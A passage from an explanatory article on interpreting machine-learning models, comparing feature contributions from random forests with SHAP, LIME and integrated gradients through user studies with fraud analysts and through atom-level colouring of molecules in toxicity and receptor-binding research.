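The forest may also be useful for its rules, since Palczewska and colleagues mention easy rule extraction as a side benefit of their method. If a bank wants a written summary of how its network treats applicants, a small mimic forest can provide both the rules and the contributions. If the bank then replaces the network with the forest, the contributions explain the model that makes the decisions, and fidelity to the old network no longer matters.

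In most other cases, a direct method is better, especially if a decision depends on which of several correlated features the network uses. A chemist with a network on her own computer and a few dozen molecules has little reason to train a forest first. If she can get the gradients and has a sensible baseline, integrated gradients take the least computation. If she can see only the network's predictions, she can use Kernel SHAP or LIME. The baseline or background data should fit the question. A buyer would compare a house with the whole dataset to explain why its predicted price is above average, but with the house next door to explain why it is predicted to cost more than that one.

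## Fraud analysts and chemists: how experts used contribution values

In their 2021 work on mimic forests, Palczewska and colleagues left it to domain experts to interpret the feature contributions but did not test whether experts could use them. The nearest evidence comes from fraud analysts who review online purchases and chemists who study molecules. In both fields, researchers explained forests that were trained on real outcomes, not to mimic a network, so they did not need to check whether the forest matched one.

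### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations with three professional analysts on a fraud-detection system in daily use. A random forest scored each payment to an online retailer for fraud risk, and human analysts accepted or declined the payments whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range.

They reviewed 1,300 payments, half of which were fraudulent. For the first 200, they saw only the transaction data, such as the shipping address and the time since the last purchase. For the next 200, they also saw the forest's score. For the last 900, they saw the score and an explanation, which came from LIME for 300 payments, SHAP for another 300, and Saabas's *treeinterpreter*, which calculates the path contributions, for the other 300. Every explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions,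 in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| data, score and path contributions | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |
| data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |

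The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to barely better than a coin toss. Path contributions restored about half of the lost accuracy, though this gain was not statistically significant. The analysts also decided faster with path contributions than with LIME or SHAP, and this difference was significant at the study's lenient 10% level. Jesus and colleagues write that all the explanations slowed the analysts compared with the score alone, but their table shows that the analysts were slightly faster with path contributions. All three analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the speed.

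The explanations also differed. On average, path contributions and SHAP had only 53% of their six features in common, or about three. The two methods correlate very highly in other large forests, but those correlations cover all features, so an expert who sees only the top six may not see the same ones from both methods.

### The same analysts with less fraud

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same analysts and the same retailer's forest, but made it more like the analysts' real work. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the real review queue. Analysts who are used to that rate may approve too many payments when half are fraudulent, which could explain why they caught so few frauds in the first study. The analysts could now escalate a payment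 to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. Each condition had 500 payments.

They also measured performance in money:

revenue lost = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue possible with perfect decisions

By their estimates, letting through a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, because it also leads to penalties and attracts more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 payment costs $80 on average, since many customers pay another way and most return.

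Two further conditions served as placebos. In one, the explanation listed randomly chosen features, and in the other it listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| with path contributions | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 2.8% |
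| with SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 1.6% |

This time, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the explanations reduced the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and the analysts did about as well with the placebos. Path contributions slowed them by 14 seconds per payment. The times include ten minutes for each escalated payment, so the slight rise in escalations accounts for about 4 of those seconds. The analysts probably spent the rest reading and checking the explanation.

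The table also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. LIME led to the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue. An analyst who approved every payment would catch no fraud, yet would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any of the seven conditions.

Path contributions may still be useful to analysts despite these results. Each condition included only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 41% with path contributions, a difference of about seven frauds that could easily be due to chance. The payments were also ones the forest was uncertain about, much like breast tissue samples 194 and 537, and explanations might help more with clearer cases. The analysts got no feedback during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was useful. Still, the apparent gain in accuracy from the first study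 did not reappear under more realistic conditions.

The explanations made the analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions. The analysts were sure of their decision for 24% of payments with the score alone and for 33% with path contributions. Random and irrelevant features did not have this effect, so the analysts could recognise an explanation that made no sense. That ability would be of little help in spotting a mimic forest's typical error. In the example of the two laboratories, a doctor would find nothing odd about an explanation that credits laboratory B, even though the network ignores that laboratory.

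In interviews, one analyst said explanations could point to data worth a closer look. Another ignored them when they did not make sense, and a third checked them against the transaction. The analysts wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments and whether the reasons matched their team's usual practice.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) describes a simulated test of how well the features listed in an explanation match those that analysts consider important. For fraudulent payments, path contributions scored 2.21, SHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05, with overlapping margins of error. Path contributions seem about as plausible to an expert as SHAP and LIME. But an analyst has to decide whether the cardholder made the purchase, and the reasons for the forest's score are only indirect evidence of that.

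### From contributions to a coloured molecule

Chemists have a more direct use for contributions, because they can change the molecule. But the features are often too numerous and too small to mean anything individually. Polishchuk (2024), a co-author of the 2011 paper that introduced the calculation, describes how Kuz'min and colleagues dealt with this in a study of 347 molecules that bind to a serotonin receptor. The features counted four-atom fragments of 7,800 kinds. The researchers divided each fragment's contribution equally among its atoms, then added up each atom's shares. If one fragment contributes +0.20 and an overlapping one −0.08, an atom that belongs to both receives 0.05 − 0.02 = +0.03. A chemist can then see a drawing of the molecule with a value at every atom.

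The forest predicted the strength of binding slightly better than a linear model did, accounting for 70% of the variation compared with 64%. The researchers also added up the atoms' values for larger parts of the molecules, and the averages from the two models had a correlation of 0.88. In both models, for example, a chlorine atom at the far end of the aromatic ring greatly lowered the predicted binding, with an average of −0.66 in the forest and −0.96 in the linear model. The averages differed more for some other groups, such as a methyl group next to the ring's point of attachment, which had an average of −0.66 in the linear model but only −0.04 in the forest.

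As a control, the researchers shuffled the measured binding strengths among the molecules and trained another forest. Its contributions were unrelated to those of the first forest. The pattern therefore depended on the measurements, not only on the calculation or the choice of molecules. Many of the trends agreed with what chemists already knew, such as the need for a chain of at least four carbon atoms between the two ends of the molecule.

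Marchese Robinson, Palczewska and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the Predictive Performance and Interpretability*, applied the colouring to forests that predict classes. Their main dataset contains 4,337 molecules with results from the Ames test, which shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. The features recorded whether a molecule contained each of 200 substructures. An atom's score was the sum of the contributions of all the substructures that contained it, and the researchers converted it into a colour:

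colour value = (atom's score + largest absolute score) / (2 × largest absolute score)

The largest absolute score is the one furthest from zero in the molecule. A value of 0 is strong red, 0.5 is yellow and 1 is strong green. Green means that the atom counts towards toxicity. Atoms start to look green at 0.54 and red at 0.25.

A chemist needs to know three things to read such an image correctly. An atom turns green when its score is 8% of the largest but turns red only at −50%. The scale is different for each molecule, so a strong green can represent a small contribution. The researchers tried a common scale, but it left most atoms yellow. The image also shows only substructures that the molecule contains, so if the forest's prediction moved towards "toxic" because a protective group was missing, that contribution does not appear.

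### Scoring the colours against known toxic groups

Chemists already know many groups of atoms that tend to cause mutations, which makes it possible to score the images. Marchese Robinson and colleagues compared the green atoms with the atoms in known toxic groups and calculated

score = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a green atom inside a toxic group, a false alarm is a green atom outside one, and a miss is a non-green atom inside a toxic group. Suppose a molecule has six atoms in toxic groups and the image shows five green atoms, four of them in those groups. That gives four hits, one false alarm and two misses, so the score is (2 × 4) / (2 × 4 + 1 + 2) = 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

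The researchers compared the forest with two linear models. On the Ames data, the forest had an average AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.854 for a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary. But the support vector machine's images had a somewhat higher median score than the forest's over 38 molecules with known toxic groups. The path contributions scored slightly higher than a method that explains the same forest by removing one feature at a time and recording the change in the prediction.

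These comparisons use few molecules. The dataset contains 2,026 that match a known toxic group, but each image took so much manual work that the researchers produced only 39, and they excluded one because it also contained a protective group. The known toxic groups are also not entirely certain. In a molecule from another dataset, experts had marked an arylhydrazide group, but the harm may come from a smaller group that forms when the body breaks it down.

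A more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the score measures how well an explanation agrees with biology, and the model may work differently. Suppose a forest recognised toxic molecules by a harmless substructure that usually accompanies a nitro group. A correct explanation would colour the harmless substructure and score badly, while one that coloured every nitro group would score well even if the forest did not use them. A high score is evidence that an explanation describes the model only if the model bases its correct predictions on the substructures that cause toxicity.

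The same limitation applies to networks. *Interpreting neural network models for toxicity prediction by extracting learned chemical features* (Walter and colleagues, 2024) explains toxicity networks directly, without a forest. The researchers checked their explanations against warnings about mutagenic groups from Derek Nexus, an expert system, and found them competitive with those of an established method. Because they used no forest, a mismatch with the known groups cannot come from a forest that copied the network badly.

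### Four questions about one molecule

An expert who asks why a molecule is "toxic" may be asking about the forest, the network or the chemistry. One molecule in the study by Marchese Robinson and colleagues illustrates the difference because it contains two known toxic groups, a nitro group and an azide group.

Suppose a network classifies molecules as toxic exactly when they contain at least one of these groups, as 55% of the training molecules do. A mimic forest agrees with the network on every molecule. Because nitro groups are more common in the data, four fifths of its trees test for nitro first and the rest test for azide first. As before when either of two groups is enough, the one that a tree tests first receives all the credit, here 1 − 0.55 = 0.45:

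contribution of nitro = 0.8 × 0.45 = +0.36

contribution of azide = 0.2 × 0.45 = +0.09

| Question | Answer for this molecule | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What moved the forest? | mostly the nitro group | feature contributions |
| What moved the network? | both groups equally | a direct method, such as Shapley values of the network (+0.225 each) |
| What would change the network's answer? | removing both groups | run the altered molecules through the network |
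| What causes mutations? | not known from either model | make the altered molecules and test them on bacteria |

The contributions answer only the first question. If used to answer the third, they would wrongly suggest that removing the nitro group is enough. The direct method does not answer the third question either, because its two equal values do not show whether the network needs both groups or only one.

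Polishchuk describes a test for the third question that works with any model, including a network. The chemist deletes a group of atoms on the computer, runs the remaining structure through the model, and subtracts the new prediction from the old one. In this example, deleting either group alone gives a difference of 0, and deleting both gives 1. The chemist can delete any set of atoms, but has to think of trying the two groups together. Deleting the middle of a molecule leaves separate pieces, which some types of features cannot describe.

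For the fourth question, chemists sometimes already have the measurements they need. Adding a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) to the sedatives alprazolam or midazolam produces a compound that does not cross from the blood into the brain. Polishchuk and his colleagues' models predicted this correctly, and deleting the group in the models showed its effect. But the evidence that the group matters in the body comes from measuring the compounds with and without it. If no such pair exists for the nitro and azide groups, the chemist has to make the altered molecules. Even then, removing a group can change properties of the whole molecule, such as how easily it dissolves in fat, so a single comparison may not show how the group caused the mutations.
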